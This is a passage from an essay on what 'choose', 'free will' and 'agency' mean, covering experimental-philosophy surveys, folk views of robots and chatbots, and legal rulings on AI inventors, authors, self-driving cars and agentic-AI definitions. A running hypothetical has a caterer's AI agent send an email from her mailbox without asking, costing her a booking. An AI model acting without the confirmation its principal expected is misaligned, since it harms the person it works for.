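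David Plunkett and Tim Sundell discuss a dispute over whether the racehorse Secretariat was an athlete in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (2013). Suppose the speaker who denies it uses "athlete" only for humans, and the speaker who affirms it uses the word for any animal that competes in a sport. Each says something true in his own sense, so they aren't contradicting each other. Plunkett and Sundell argue that they still disagree, because the second speaker is also recommending a way of using the word and the first is rejecting it. Plunkett and Sundell call this a *metalinguistic negotiation*. The speakers needn't disagree about what "athlete" means in English, because they are arguing about what it *should* mean.

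Whether a horse counts as an athlete matters because "athlete" is a term of respect and a list of athletes has a limited number of places. If a horse takes one, a human athlete is left off.

Chalmers allows for such arguments, which he calls "the ethics of terminology", a phrase he takes from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. He thinks the astronomers who argued about Pluto were arguing about how best to use the word "planet". He also applies this idea to the term "free will". Someone who thinks the term helps us judge people's actions has a reason to use it for freedom₁, so that we can say people have free will. Someone who thinks it encourages cruel punishment has a reason to use it for freedom₂, so that we can say they don't.

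An argument about a word is worth having when people will act on the word without hearing its definition. One way to check is to offer both sides a subscript to mark a separate sense of the word. If people arguing about whether the racehorse Secretariat was an athlete are happy to call him an athlete₂, they can stop. If both sides want the plain word, they should say what they expect to follow from using it. "It decides who gets the honor" is a good answer, and they can then argue about whether horses should get it, though agreeing that Secretariat was an athlete won't teach them anything about the horse.

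Plunkett and Sundell's account also has a weakness: people rarely say they are negotiating. A man who insists that horses can't be athletes may think he is stating a plain fact, and he may be mistaken about English. He is more likely to be recommending a usage if he would still object after a linguist proved to him that most people use "athlete" for horses too.

In private, Ann and Ben have no reason to keep arguing about whether the program chose to send the caterer's email. But suppose the program's developer publishes an apology that begins, "Our agent chose to send the message." Many readers will take this to mean nobody at the company did anything wrong, so Ben could suggest the company instead write, "Our program sent the message without asking, because we had not made it ask."

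## What people mean by choice, control and agency

Ben expects readers to take "our agent chose to send the message" as an excuse for the company. He is guessing how other people understand a word, as others have done. Malcolm assumed that English speakers would side with Moore, and Harris relied mostly on introspection. The philosopher Robert Kane, an incompatibilist, wrote that in his experience "most ordinary persons start out as natural incompatibilists", while many compatibilists say that ordinary people agree with them. Since the early 2000s, some philosophers and psychologists have been asking ordinary people what they think.

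Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2006) argue in *Is Incompatibilism Intuitive?* that incompatibilists have more to lose than compatibilists if ordinary usage doesn't support their view. Incompatibilism requires more for free action, because some events in people's heads must be undetermined or have a special kind of cause. This requirement is reasonable if it is part of what people have always meant by "free", but otherwise it's hard to see why anyone would revise the concept to make it harder to satisfy. A compatibilist whose view conflicted with ordinary usage could still propose a concept that is easier to satisfy, as Vargas does.

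### The predicted bank robbery

Nahmias and his colleagues tested a prediction that they thought incompatibilists were committed to: if people read a story in which determinism is true, most will say that nobody in it acts of their own free will or is morally responsible. The participants were Florida State University students who had never taken a college philosophy course.

In the first story, a supercomputer knows all the laws of nature and the complete state of the world on a day in 2150. It deduces that Jeremy Hall, who won't be born for another twenty years, will rob a bank at 6 p.m. on January 26, 2195, and he does. In the second, a universe restarts repeatedly from the same conditions, and Jill decides to steal the same necklace every time. In the third, genes and upbringing completely cause everyone's beliefs and values. A selfish family adopts Fred, and a kind one adopts his identical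 twin, Barney. Each later finds a wallet with $1,000, and Fred keeps the money while Barney returns it.

| Story | Acted of their own free will | Morally responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Jeremy robs a bank | 76% | 83% |
| Jeremy saves a child | 68% | 88% |
| Jeremy goes jogging | 79% | not asked |
| Jill steals a necklace | 66% | 77% |
| Fred keeps the wallet | 76% | 60% |
| Barney returns the wallet | 76% | 64% |

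The stories never mention "determinism". In earlier surveys, the researchers had found that most people either didn't know the word or thought it meant roughly the opposite of free will. People who use it that way will agree that determinism rules out free will, but their agreement only shows how they use the word.

The prediction failed in every version. A weakness of the supercomputer story is that it is easy to read as a story about prediction. The diner's friends might predict that she'll have the soup without anyone thinking that she had to have it. The story about Jill avoids this problem. It produced the lowest figure for free will, but two-thirds of the students still said that she acted freely.

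### Bill and Universe A

A year later, Nichols and Knobe (2007), in *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, got both the same result and the opposite one in a single experiment. They described two universes to undergraduates at the University of Utah. In Universe A, whatever happened before completely causes everything that happens, so John's decision to have French fries at lunch had to happen. Universe B is the same except for human decisions. Mary also decides to have French fries there, but she could have decided on something else even if everything before her decision had been the same.

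Over 90 percent said that Universe B was more like ours. Nichols had already found that children and adults were more likely to say that a pot of water had to boil than that a girl had to steal a candy bar. So most of these people seem to believe that choices are undetermined. That doesn't show that they *mean* an undetermined act by "choice". We believe that cats are animals, but we would still call them cats if they turned out to be robots controlled from Mars, as Putnam imagined.

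Nichols and Knobe then asked one group whether a person in Universe A could be fully morally responsible for their actions, and 86 percent said no. Another group read that Bill, who lives in Universe A, burns down his house with his wife and three children inside so that he can be with his secretary. In that group, 72 percent said Bill is fully morally responsible. In a shorter version of the story, 50 percent said it was possible that he was.

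These answers are inconsistent, because if Bill is fully responsible in Universe A, then full responsibility is possible there. Only 14 percent of the first group thought it was possible. The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so the groups were probably much alike. In that case, at least 72 − 14 = 58 percent of the students would have contradicted themselves if they had answered both questions, or at least 36 percent with the shorter story. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people consistently apply one rule for responsibility.

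Nichols and Knobe suspected that Bill made people angry. To test this, they compared a rapist with a man who cheats on his taxes, so that both questions were about a particular person. A clear majority said that the rapist could be fully responsible in Universe A, but most said that the tax cheat couldn't. In Universe B, most people thought that either man could be. Nichols and Knobe lean toward the view that people hold an incompatibilist theory and that anger makes them misapply it, much as you might overrate a poem because your best friend wrote it. They admit that emotion may instead be part of how we properly judge responsibility, and that a question about nobody in particular may fail to arouse it.

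Anger can't be the whole explanation, because 79 percent said that Jeremy went jogging of his own free will, and jogging doesn't make people angry. Nichols and Knobe would give this result less weight, because they regard "free will" as a philosopher's term and trust only the answers about responsibility. In 2014 Adam Feltz and Florian Cova pooled the available studies and concluded that emotion makes little difference to these judgments.

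### Imagining the wrong universe

Eddy Nahmias and Dylan Murray proposed in 2010 that many people who give the incompatibilist answer have misunderstood Universe A. If determinism is true, the diner's wish for soup had causes, but it still causes her to order soup. If she were instead going to order soup whatever she wanted, her wishes would make no difference, which Nahmias and Murray call *bypassing*. They asked people whether, in the universe they had read about, what a person wants or decides affects what that person does. Most of those who denied that anyone was responsible said it has no effect, and most of those who thought people were responsible disagreed.

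If this is right, the 86 percent were denying responsibility in a world where deciding has no effect, and even compatibilists would deny it there. But the causation could run the other way. A student who concludes that nobody in Universe A really decides anything may therefore agree that decisions have no effect there. David Rose and Shaun Nichols argued for this direction in 2013 by statistically comparing the two causal models.

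People who give the compatibilist answer make mistakes too. Some assume that the people in the story could have broken the chain of causes, and call them free for that reason. In 2015 Adam Feltz and Melissa Millan reported that many people called an agent free even when the story said he was fated to act as he did. Such answers show an unwillingness to deny freedom in any story more than a belief that freedom is compatible with determinism.

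Studies disagree about whether most people think free will is incompatible with determinism. *Intuitions about Free Will and the Failure to Comprehend Determinism* lists about as many papers on each side. In a 2025 comment on the blog post *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?*, the researcher Sam Murray said that he and two colleagues had found people's answers about determinism inconsistent. Determinism may be hard to imagine for someone with five minutes and no prior interest in it, and better wording may not fix that.

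### Soup in sixteen languages

Most of these studies questioned American students. Hannikainen, Machery and colleagues (2019), in *For Whom Does Determinism Undermine Moral Responsibility?*, put similar questions to 5,268 people in twenty countries, in sixteen languages. About half read a version of Universe A in which John has vegetable soup instead of fries, which makes him very similar to the diner. Bill again kills his family, but with a bomb. The researchers then checked whether people had understood that the murder had to happen, and excluded the 31 percent who had not from the main analysis.

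The remaining 1,645 people were almost evenly divided, with 47 percent saying that Bill acted freely. On a scale from 1 to 7, with a midpoint of 4, they gave him an average of 3.3 for control, 4.7 for blame and 5.0 for punishment. Philosophers on both sides tend to assume that control and blame go together in everyday thinking, but on average these people thought that Bill deserved blame and punishment for a murder he had little control over.

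Everyone else read a story based on an example by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Scientists have secretly put a chip in Martin's brain. If he decides not to kill his friend Adam, they will use it to change his mind. Martin decides on his own to kill Adam, so they never use the chip. He couldn't have avoided the murder in the end, but 82 percent of this group said he acted freely, and their average ratings were 5.0 for his control and 5.9 for his blame.

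Many people therefore seem to care more about where an action came from than about whether the person had an alternative, although the two stories also differ in other ways, including the number of victims. This counts against Hooker's version of the strict sense, which requires a power to refuse, because Martin couldn't have refused for long.

In Europe, the Americas and the Middle East, people judged Martin to be freer and more blameworthy than Bill. In mainland China and Hong Kong, the researchers found no clear difference between the two men on any of their four questions. They connect this with earlier evidence that people in East Asia explain behavior more by circumstances and less by character. Translation may also have contributed. An answer given in Chinese is evidence about the Chinese phrase the translator picked, so it can't show that anyone has misused the English word "freely".

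People also took a short test with questions such as how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes. The answer is 5 minutes, though 100 is tempting. Those who did better were less likely to say that Bill acted freely. The correlation was only −0.16, so test scores account for less than 3 percent of the variation in answers about Bill. This gives incompatibilists only weak evidence that careful people end up agreeing with them.

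### Definitions in people's own words

In a study published in 2010, Andrew Monroe and Bertram Malle avoided the problem of describing determinism by asking undergraduates what it means to have free will. About two-thirds of the answers mentioned making a decision or choice. About a third mentioned doing what you want, and slightly fewer mentioned acting without constraints. Hardly anybody mentioned souls or breaks in the chain of causes.

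This looks like Chalmers's freedom₁, the ability to do what one wants. But people leave a lot out of definitions, and someone who defines free will as making your own choices may still think, if asked, that a choice has to be undetermined. The most popular definition also leaves us where Ann and Ben started, because it explains "free will" using "choice".

Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) ran four studies in which they tried to weaken people's belief in free will and looked for an effect on their moral judgments. Undermining the general belief made no difference to how much people blamed a wrongdoer, but how much choice they thought that wrongdoer had made a large difference. This suggests that people use "choice" mainly to distinguish between cases, as Austin would have expected. For example, they use it to distinguish a clerk who takes money from the till from one who hands it over to a man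 with a gun.

The wording of the survey scenarios provides some further, incidental evidence. Jill "decides" to steal the necklace every time the universe starts again, and John "decides" to have soup although it had to happen. The researchers disagree about free will, but they all found it natural to say that people in a deterministic universe decide things. If deciding literally required an undetermined act, these sentences would be contradictions, like "married bachelor". The evidence isn't strong, because readers accept almost anything in a story. Still, it suggests that "decide" requires less than "free will" does, and that we may learn little about "decide" from surveys about "free will".

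### Triangles, companies and robots

People readily describe things as choosing even when they don't believe those things have minds. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a rectangle with an opening in it. When asked what had happened, all but one of the students described the shapes as living things, for example as a bully chasing a couple. Presumably none of them thought the shapes had minds. So when a programmer writes that a model "decided" to call the calculator, the sentence alone doesn't show whether she believes the model has a mind.

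In 2008 Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz asked people how natural various sentences about a corporation sounded. People found it natural to say that the corporation intended or decided something, but odd to say that it was feeling joy. In ordinary English, then, something can apparently decide without being able to feel. That counts against the claim that ordinary usage restricts deciding to conscious beings, unless talk of companies is just shorthand for talk of the people who run them.

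In a 2007 study by Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner, more than 2,000 people compared thirteen characters two at a time, including a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot. They judged, for example, which of the two was more capable of feeling pain or of planning. The answers to eighteen such questions varied along two main dimensions. The researchers called one *experience*, which included hunger, fear and pain, and the other *agency*, which included self-control, planning, memory and thought. The robot scored near zero on experience and in the middle on agency, while God scored high on agency and low on experience.

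The researchers chose "agency" as a label for a group of answers that went together. Nobody had asked people about the word itself, so the answers don't show that people think robots have some agency. McDermott's advice about naming programs applies here too. If the researchers had called the dimension G0034, we would learn only that people think a robot can plan and remember better than a frog. In 2017, Kara Weisman, Carol Dweck and Ellen Markman found three dimensions instead, and "having free will" was grouped with bodily states like hunger rather than with remembering and perceiving.

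Nahmias, Corey Allen and Bradley Loveall found something similar when they asked people about imaginary humanoid robots. Whether people thought a robot had free will depended more on whether they thought it had feelings, especially emotions, than on how well they thought it could reason. Their explanation is that nothing can matter to a robot that feels nothing. This is close to what Keshet said about language models, so his strict sense has some popular support here, though the finding doesn't support requiring an undetermined act.

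Ben suggested earlier that talk of machines choosing is figurative. Markus Kneer and Michael Stuart tested a version of this idea in 2021. They told 513 people about a human, a company or a robot that knowingly risks causing serious harm. People ascribed similar levels of knowledge and blame to all three. The researchers also gave them a chance to say that the robot "knew" of the risk only metaphorically, but on the whole they didn't. This makes it harder for Ben to dismiss what they say as a figure of speech, though it doesn't prove that they meant it literally, since few of us have a settled view about when we are speaking literally.

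Surveys about language models have mostly asked about consciousness and human likeness, not choice. In a survey Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming published in 2024, about two-thirds of 300 Americans thought ChatGPT might have at least some degree of experience, and those who used it more were more inclined to think so. In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported on more than 12,000 metaphors for AI collected from Americans over twelve months. Some people compared AI to a tool, others to a brain, a friend or a thief, and over the year the metaphors became about a third more humanlike. These answers date from 2023 and 2024, when most people knew AI as a chatbot that answered questions. Many more programs now act on someone's behalf, as the caterer's did, so what people mean when they say a program "chose" may have changed, and may well change again.

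### Vehicles that nobody writes about

Someone who doesn't trust surveys might look up a word's ordinary meaning in a dictionary, or count how people use the word in a corpus, a large searchable collection of texts. In *Testing Ordinary Meaning*, Tobia (2020) compared both methods with people's own judgments. His first experiment had 206 participants and tested the word "vehicle". One group said whether each of ten things was a vehicle. A second group had a dictionary definition, "a means of carrying or transporting something", and a third had corpus data, including the words that most often appear near "vehicle" and some sentences containing it. Tobia replaced "vehicle" with the made-up word "ailac" for the second and third groups so that they wouldn't rely on what they already knew.

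He repeated the experiment with 96 American judges and 25 things. All of the judges who answered from their own knowledge said that a bus is a vehicle, but only 68 percent of those using corpus data did. About 81 percent of the corpus group wrongly excluded airplanes. The dictionary group included too much. Most of them said that a baby carrier worn on the shoulder was a vehicle, and about 32 percent said the same of a pair of crutches, compared with 8 percent of the judges who had no definition. Law students and the general public gave similar answers. A larger experiment with 2,835 people and ten words, including "weapon", "food" and "labor", also found large differences between the methods. By most of Tobia's calculations, someone who relied on a dictionary or corpus data alone would be wrong in 20 to 35 percent of cases.

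Definitions and corpora fail for different reasons. A definition has to cover every accepted use in a few words, so it leaves out the features of typical examples and includes things nobody would think of. A corpus records what people write about, and they write about cars far more than horse-drawn carriages. When they write about an airplane, they call it an airplane rather than a vehicle. Tobia uses the term "Nonappearance Fallacy" for inferring that a word doesn't apply to something because that use is absent from the corpus.

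He confirmed this explanation by asking other people how far each thing was *prototypically* a vehicle and how far it was *technically* one. The corpus group's answers had a correlation of 0.93 with the "prototypically" ratings, and the dictionary group's answers had a correlation of 0.95 with the "technically" ratings. People's unaided judgments had a correlation of 0.99 with the "technically" ratings, though this was for only ten items.

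The same thing would probably happen with "choose". The definition "to make a selection" covers the thermostat and the sorting machine. A corpus would presumably show people choosing things like careers and candidates, and someone who relied on it might conclude that machines never choose. Tobia's distinction may also explain why people say that a program chose the calculator and then, when pressed, that it didn't *really* choose. They could mean first that the word technically applies, and then that the case is a poor example of choosing.

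Surveys have their own faults. About 5 percent of Tobia's participants denied that a car is a vehicle, so some of them were probably not paying attention. A yes-or-no question also removes the context that speakers normally rely on. A "no vehicles" sign means something different at a park gate than at the entrance to a car ferry. Corpora have the advantage of showing people using a word for their own purposes instead of a researcher's. Lee and Mouritsen (2021), in *The Corpus and the Critics*, recommend them for filling gaps left by dictionaries and by judges' intuitions. Thomas Lee has since worked with Tobia, his critic, on *Triangulating Ordinary Meaning* (Tobia, Egbert and Lee 2023), which proposes using dictionaries, corpora and surveys together. It is reassuring when all three agree, but when they don't, as with airplanes, we have to know why each one goes wrong before we can decide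 which to rely on.

### How large a majority

A poll seems a reasonable way to find out what people mean, though Turing thought it absurd to use one to settle what machines can do. It is harder to decide what to do with the minority. Nobody worries about the 5 percent who say that a car isn't a vehicle. But Tobia's participants split about evenly on whether a canoe is one, and he concludes that there may be no fact about whether the ordinary meaning includes canoes. The survey results about free will fall between these two cases.

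Tobia didn't decide how many people have to agree before something belongs to the ordinary meaning of a word, so he calculated his results for 50, 75 and 90 percent. We can apply the same thresholds to Jeremy. He acts of his own free will in all three versions at 50 percent and in none of them at 90 percent. At 75 percent, he acts of his own free will when he robs the bank or goes jogging, but not when he saves the child. The last result is silly, since the differences between the versions were small enough to be due to chance, but the other two thresholds are no better justified.

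A stable majority could also have more than one explanation. Perhaps people have a compatibilist concept and misunderstand Universe A, or an incompatibilist one that they forget when they're angry. They might instead have two concepts, or one concept whose standard varies with context, as it does for "tall". A tall six-year-old is shorter than a short basketball player, but "tall" isn't ambiguous. Similarly, the standard for responsibility might rise when someone asks whether it is *possible* to be *fully* responsible, and fall when we think about Bill.

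We could test the last idea by checking whether people feel any need to take back one of their two judgments, since nobody who calls both the child tall and the player short feels that need. Nichols and Knobe told some participants about the conflict between the earlier answers and asked which judgment they would keep. About half kept the judgment that Bill was responsible, and half the judgment that nobody in Universe A could be. But they were asked to pick one, so we don't know how many would have preferred to keep both.

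The survey results show that Kane's claim that ordinary people start out as incompatibilists is too simple, and so is the claim that they start out as compatibilists. Some people, but not all, use "free will" to mean a power to have done otherwise with the whole past unchanged, so Harris can't claim that everyone means this, and Dennett can't claim that nobody does. When a philosopher's only argument for a definition is that it's what we all mean, the surveys are a good reason to ask for another argument.

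Even if everyone gave the same answer, we wouldn't know whether the diner's order was undetermined, or whether to blame her for anything. The people who said that Bill had little control and deserved severe punishment may be confused, or they may have noticed that blame doesn't depend on control in the way philosophers suppose, and we can't find out which by asking more people.

Ben's worry about the apology is much easier to test. He could show half of a group of readers the company's sentence and the other half his own version, then ask everyone who should pay for the lost wedding. If the two halves answered differently, he would have good evidence that the company's wording matters, even if none of the readers could define "chose".

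## Whose meaning counts in law

Ann and Ben can stop using a word when it causes trouble, but a judge often can't, because the word is in the statute she has to apply. If Congress has promised patents to inventors and someone applies for one on a machine's behalf, she has to decide whether the machine is an inventor and can't just say that it depends on what "inventor" means.

### Inventors and individuals

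Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, built an AI system called DABUS. In July 2019 he applied for US patents on two things he said it had invented, a "Fractal Container" and a "Neural Flame", and named DABUS as the only inventor. Inventors have to sign an oath or declaration, so Thaler submitted one on DABUS's behalf, along with a document assigning all of its rights to himself. The patent office refused the applications, and the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears US patent cases, upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022).

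The judges needed to decide only whether software can be an individual, because since 2011 the Patent Act has defined an inventor as "the individual" who "invented or discovered" the thing in question. They said the case might seem to call for an inquiry into the nature of invention, but they declined to "ponder these metaphysical matters".

Congress hadn't defined "individual" in the Patent Act, so the judges looked for its ordinary meaning. They relied mainly on a 2012 decision in which the Supreme Court observed that people who say "the individual left the room" unmistakably mean a human being. Under that decision, "individual" in a federal statute means a human unless Congress indicated that it intended something else. The judges found no such indication in the Patent Act, which requires an inventor to believe "himself or herself" to be the original inventor and doesn't include "itself".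 They also cited two dictionaries that both list a single human being as the first meaning of "individual".

The dictionaries are the weakest part of this argument. A zoologist who counts forty individuals in a colony of seals is using "individual" correctly, and the first sense in a dictionary entry isn't always the most common, since some editors put the oldest first. Precedent is much stronger evidence, because Congress can be expected to know how courts will read a word it uses in statute after statute. Thaler's best reply was that "whoever" invents something can get a patent under another section of the Act, and in federal law "whoever" includes companies. The judges answered that the same section makes patents subject to the Act's other conditions, including its definition of an inventor.

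The judges never asked what DABUS had done. Thaler said he had contributed nothing to the conception of either invention, the patent office didn't dispute this, and the judges assumed it was true. Stones Law's *A Failure of Fact* objects that the argument therefore skipped how the container and the light came about, which might have shown who the true inventor was. Perhaps Thaler set the problem and recognized which of the system's many outputs was worth keeping. Ann and Ben would have wanted to see the log, but the judges didn't need it, because once they had decided that software isn't an individual, they had no reason to interpret the other half of the definition, "invented or discovered". So the decision isn't evidence for or against machines being able to invent things.

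An Australian judge had reached the opposite result a year earlier. Australia's Patents Act does not define "inventor". In the Federal Court of Australia's *Thaler v Commissioner of Patents* (2021), Justice Beach treated the word as an agent noun, a noun for whoever or whatever does what the verb describes. On this reading, an inventor is "a person or thing that invents", in the words of a summary by Conventus Law (2021). A dishwasher, likewise, can be a person or a machine. But "voter" has the same form, and nobody thinks that a voting machine is a voter. The form of the word "inventor" therefore does not settle what kinds of things can invent.

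Beach's better argument, from the purpose of the Act, was that an invention with no human inventor would otherwise get no protection. Five other judges of the Federal Court of Australia reversed his decision in *Commissioner of Patents v Thaler* (2022). There too the parties had agreed that the invention was DABUS's output, so the question that would have most interested Ann and Ben never came up.

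### The author of a picture

Thaler also tried to register the copyright in a picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, and named another of his systems, the Creativity Machine, as its author. The Copyright Act doesn't define "author", so the D.C. Circuit in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) worked out the word's meaning from the rest of the statute. Copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus seventy years, some of the author's rights pass to a widow, widower or children, and transferring a copyright requires a signature. These provisions don't fit a machine, which has no comparable lifespan, no family and no signature.

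The judges admitted that none of these is a requirement for being an author. Many authors have no children. Married women in the nineteenth century wrote books that copyright protected, although the law didn't let them own the copyrights. The judges argued that the provisions, taken together, fit people but not machines.

The joint-work provision differs from the others on the list because it depends on intention. Two people produce a joint work only if they intend to merge their contributions, and the judges wrote that "Machines lack minds and do not intend anything." Searle would have agreed and gave arguments for his view, but the judges gave none. The Federal Circuit had been more careful when it declined to decide whether an AI system can form beliefs. The ruling against Thaler doesn't depend on the judges' remark about minds, because the other provisions support the same conclusion.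 A lawyer who quotes the remark as a finding about machines will be overstating its significance.

The Act also allows an employer, which may be a company, to be "considered the author" of what its employees create. Congress can evidently stipulate that something without a mind counts as an author when it has a reason to, but it hasn't done so for software.

Thaler argued late in the case that he was the author because he had built and used the machine. That might have been the more useful question, but he hadn't raised it with the Copyright Office, so the judges refused to consider it. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal on March 2, 2026 (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). It gave no reasons, and its refusal doesn't mean the justices agreed with the lower court. Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a commentary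 on the case, supports the rule that authors must be human but predicts that it will have little practical effect.

### A driver with no seat

In November 2015 Google asked the American road safety agency who or what would count as the driver of a car it was designing without a steering wheel or pedals. Federal safety standards often mention the driver, for example by requiring controls that the driver can reach, and the agency's regulations define a driver as "the occupant of a motor vehicle seated immediately behind the steering control system."

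Nobody in Google's car would meet that definition. NHTSA (2016) pointed out in its reply that even a passenger who could locate the steering system and sit right behind it would be unable to drive. The agency therefore decided that the driver was "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving", which in this car was the self-driving system.

The agency defined a driver as a seated occupant, which a computer is not. If the agency had read that definition the way the Federal Circuit read the Patent Act, Google's car would have had no driver. Instead, it started from Google's description of what the system would do and considered the purpose of the word "driver". Many of the standards that mention a driver exist so that whoever steers the car can see what is happening and work the controls, and this purpose still makes sense when a computer steers.

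The agency wouldn't interpret every word broadly, however. Its brake standard requires service brakes that work "by means of a foot control", and it noted that the self-driving system would have neither feet nor hands. Google argued that the system could brake electronically, but the agency replied that this didn't overcome the plain language of the rule. It reasoned the same way about headlamps, which the driver must be able to switch with a simple movement of the hand or foot. But another standard requires the service brake to be "depressed" before the car can shift out of park, and the agency agreed that this doesn't necessarily take a human foot.

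The agency says an interpretation may clarify a rule but may not change its substance or contradict its clear language. "Foot" seems no clearer than "occupant" or "seated". The agency might answer that a car without a foot brake fails the brake rule, but that it needed some reading of "driver" to say how dozens of other rules applied to the car.

It left a good deal to rulemaking, the slower process in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments from the public and then amends its regulations:

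- whether to update the definition of "driver" itself;
- what to do about brakes, turn signals and headlamps whose standards mention hands or feet;
- how to test whether a control is "operable by" a computer, or a warning light "visible to" one;
- whether the system's sensors show it as much as mirrors show a person;
- whether a car that no human can drive needs windshield wipers.

The agency had accepted Google's argument that the computer was the driver under certain standards, but it couldn't treat the car as compliant even with those standards until it had such tests. Google therefore still couldn't sell the car, though in the meantime it could apply for exemptions by showing that its design was equally safe.

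The two methods differ partly because courts and the agency have different powers. Judges can't amend a statute, and if they misread one, only Congress or a higher court can correct the mistake. The agency had written the definition it was interpreting, could replace it later, and told Google that it might withdraw its interpretation if new facts emerged.

### Definitions made in advance

Lawmakers can prevent some of these disputes by defining the word in the statute. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every American state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means "used independently to initiate an action or respond to electronic records", in whole or in part, "without review or action by an individual". Under the Act, two such programs can form a contract even if no individual was aware of their actions.

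Without this definition, a court might have had to decide whether a program can have authority to act for a company, or whether an agreement can exist when no mind agreed to anything. Under the general law of agency, an agent is someone who consents to act for someone else. The drafters borrowed the word without that requirement, and in their commentary they called the electronic agent a tool of the person who uses it.

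The caterer's program qualifies because it sends messages that nobody has reviewed. If it accepts a booking while she is asleep, she probably has a contract, and no court has to ask whether the program chose to accept. A thermostat also seems to fit the Act's wording, since it is an automated means of initiating an action. But the Act applies only to transactions, so fitting the wording has no legal consequence for a thermostat, and Ann can't cite the Act as evidence that thermostats are agents in any other sense.

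British lawmakers did something similar for control. For years, courts had to apply the ordinary meaning of "driving" to odd cases. In 1974, for example, the Court of Appeal in England held that a man who pushed his car with his shoulder while keeping one hand on the steering wheel wasn't driving it. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously if it is "controlled not by an individual but by equipment of the vehicle" and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention" in the driving. The Act defines control as control of the vehicle's motion.

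Parliament's definition is close to the engineering sense, so a court need not ask whether the equipment decides anything, or whether a passenger who could seize the wheel is in control. Diplomats have failed for years to agree on what "human control" of a weapon means, but Parliament could settle the matter for cars on British roads by majority vote. Some disputes will remain, such as whether a man who looks up from his phone every few seconds is monitoring the road with a view to intervening.

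Lawmakers can't define every word they use in a definition. Congress defined "inventor" using the word "individual", which it left undefined, so the ordinary meaning of "individual" still mattered. A stipulated definition therefore often only moves the question to another word. It works best when people rarely disagree about that word. "Individual" separates people from machines fairly well, which may be why the drafters of all three statutes used it.

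### Eleven definitions of agentic AI

Official bodies are now trying to define programs like the caterer's. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) surveys how eleven documents handle "agentic AI", roughly AI that carries out multi-step tasks on its own. The documents include the European Union's AI Act, guidance from Singapore, New Zealand and New South Wales, an academic paper and a bank's press release.

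They mainly object that these documents describe deliberation where there is only prediction. They quote a European Commission report that says such systems make "judgment calls and weigh tradeoffs", and New South Wales guidance that says agents "perceive, plan, reason, decide, learn and act". In their view, a language model does none of this, because it only generates a probable next token. They fear that regulators will try to supervise a machine's judgment when they should be inspecting what its developer allowed it to do.

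The practical advice is good. The caterer lost her booking because the program had access to her mailbox and nobody had required it to ask before sending. An inspector can check both facts without a theory of mind. Osmond and Jego similarly define autonomy as the absence of a human confirmation step between the model's output and the action. The electronic transactions act used nearly the same idea in 1999 in the phrase "without review or action by an individual".

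Their argument against the word "decide" is much weaker. Saying that a program predicts tokens does not rule out that it compares two options, just as saying that the diner is a mass of cells does not rule out that she does. They also write that a model predicts tokens in order to minimize a loss function, but that describes training. A model in use is normally no longer being adjusted, as they themselves insist when they criticize the claim that agents learn. The definition they propose instead describes a system that pursues goals by "autonomously perceiving context, planning, and executing multi-step actions". They should not use "planning" in their own definition if they think the word is too human for New South Wales to use.

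They are also inconsistent about what constrains a program. They tell the UK's data protection regulator that an agent is "strictly bound" by its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, and by the tools it can use. But they dismiss two legal scholars' suggestion that a program check its own plans against a treaty as mere prompting and no real constraint. The second position is better. Removing a program's access to a mailbox prevents it from sending email, but instructing it not to send any might not.

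The complaint about deliberation also does not apply to most of the law. The AI Act is the only document in the survey that binds companies directly, and it describes systems that infer how to generate outputs and have "varying levels of autonomy". Osmond and Jego criticize that wording too, but for treating autonomy as a matter of degree, not for attributing deliberation to machines. The mental vocabulary is mostly in guidance and publicity. A court might still turn to guidance when a statute is unclear, so it would be sensible to remove words that invite an argument about minds, whether or not they are false.

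### Asking a language model

When lawmakers haven't defined a word, judges need evidence of what people ordinarily mean by it. Dictionaries and collections of text both misled Tobia's participants. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a judge on a federal appeals court in Atlanta, suggested that judges might also consult language models, which were trained on an enormous amount of ordinary writing.

In his first case, *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, a man had installed a trampoline at ground level in a client's backyard, and the question was whether this was "landscaping", which his insurance covered. The court decided the case on another ground, but Newsom added his own opinion reporting what chatbots had told him about the word. Later that year, in *United States v. Deleon*, he repeatedly asked several models what it means to "physically restrain" someone. The answers varied a little, and he thought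 that what they shared might be evidence of the core of the ordinary meaning.

Miller, in *Extraordinary Meaning*, thinks practical problems make it undesirable at present for courts to widely adopt the use of language models to find ordinary meaning. One problem is that the answers depend on temperature, a setting that determines how readily a model picks less probable words. Miller asked a model for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" at several settings. It soon produced gibberish at the maximum, and at the default it added the maintenance of outdoor spaces, which it hadn't mentioned at the minimum. Two answers differed even at the minimum. One listed building terraces among typical activities, and the other listed arranging outdoor furniture.

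Miller regards that last difference as slight. But a trampoline is more like garden furniture than a terrace, so an insurer might prefer to show the judge the list with the terraces. Miller recommends that judges who use these models register their plan in advance, agree on a standard model, keep the temperature low, collect many answers and save them for others to check. These steps would make it harder to pick a convenient answer.

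A judge who asks a language model what a word means can't assume that the answer is right. The model writes something like a dictionary entry, which may have the same faults as one. Its training text probably included dictionaries and court opinions as well as conversation, so the judge can't easily tell whose usage the answer reflects. Most of that text may also be much more recent than the statute. For words like "choose", the answer may also reflect how the developer trained the model to talk about itself. If a judge asked a chatbot whether software chooses things, the answer would partly be the developer's, and the developer might be the defendant.

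### Fair warning

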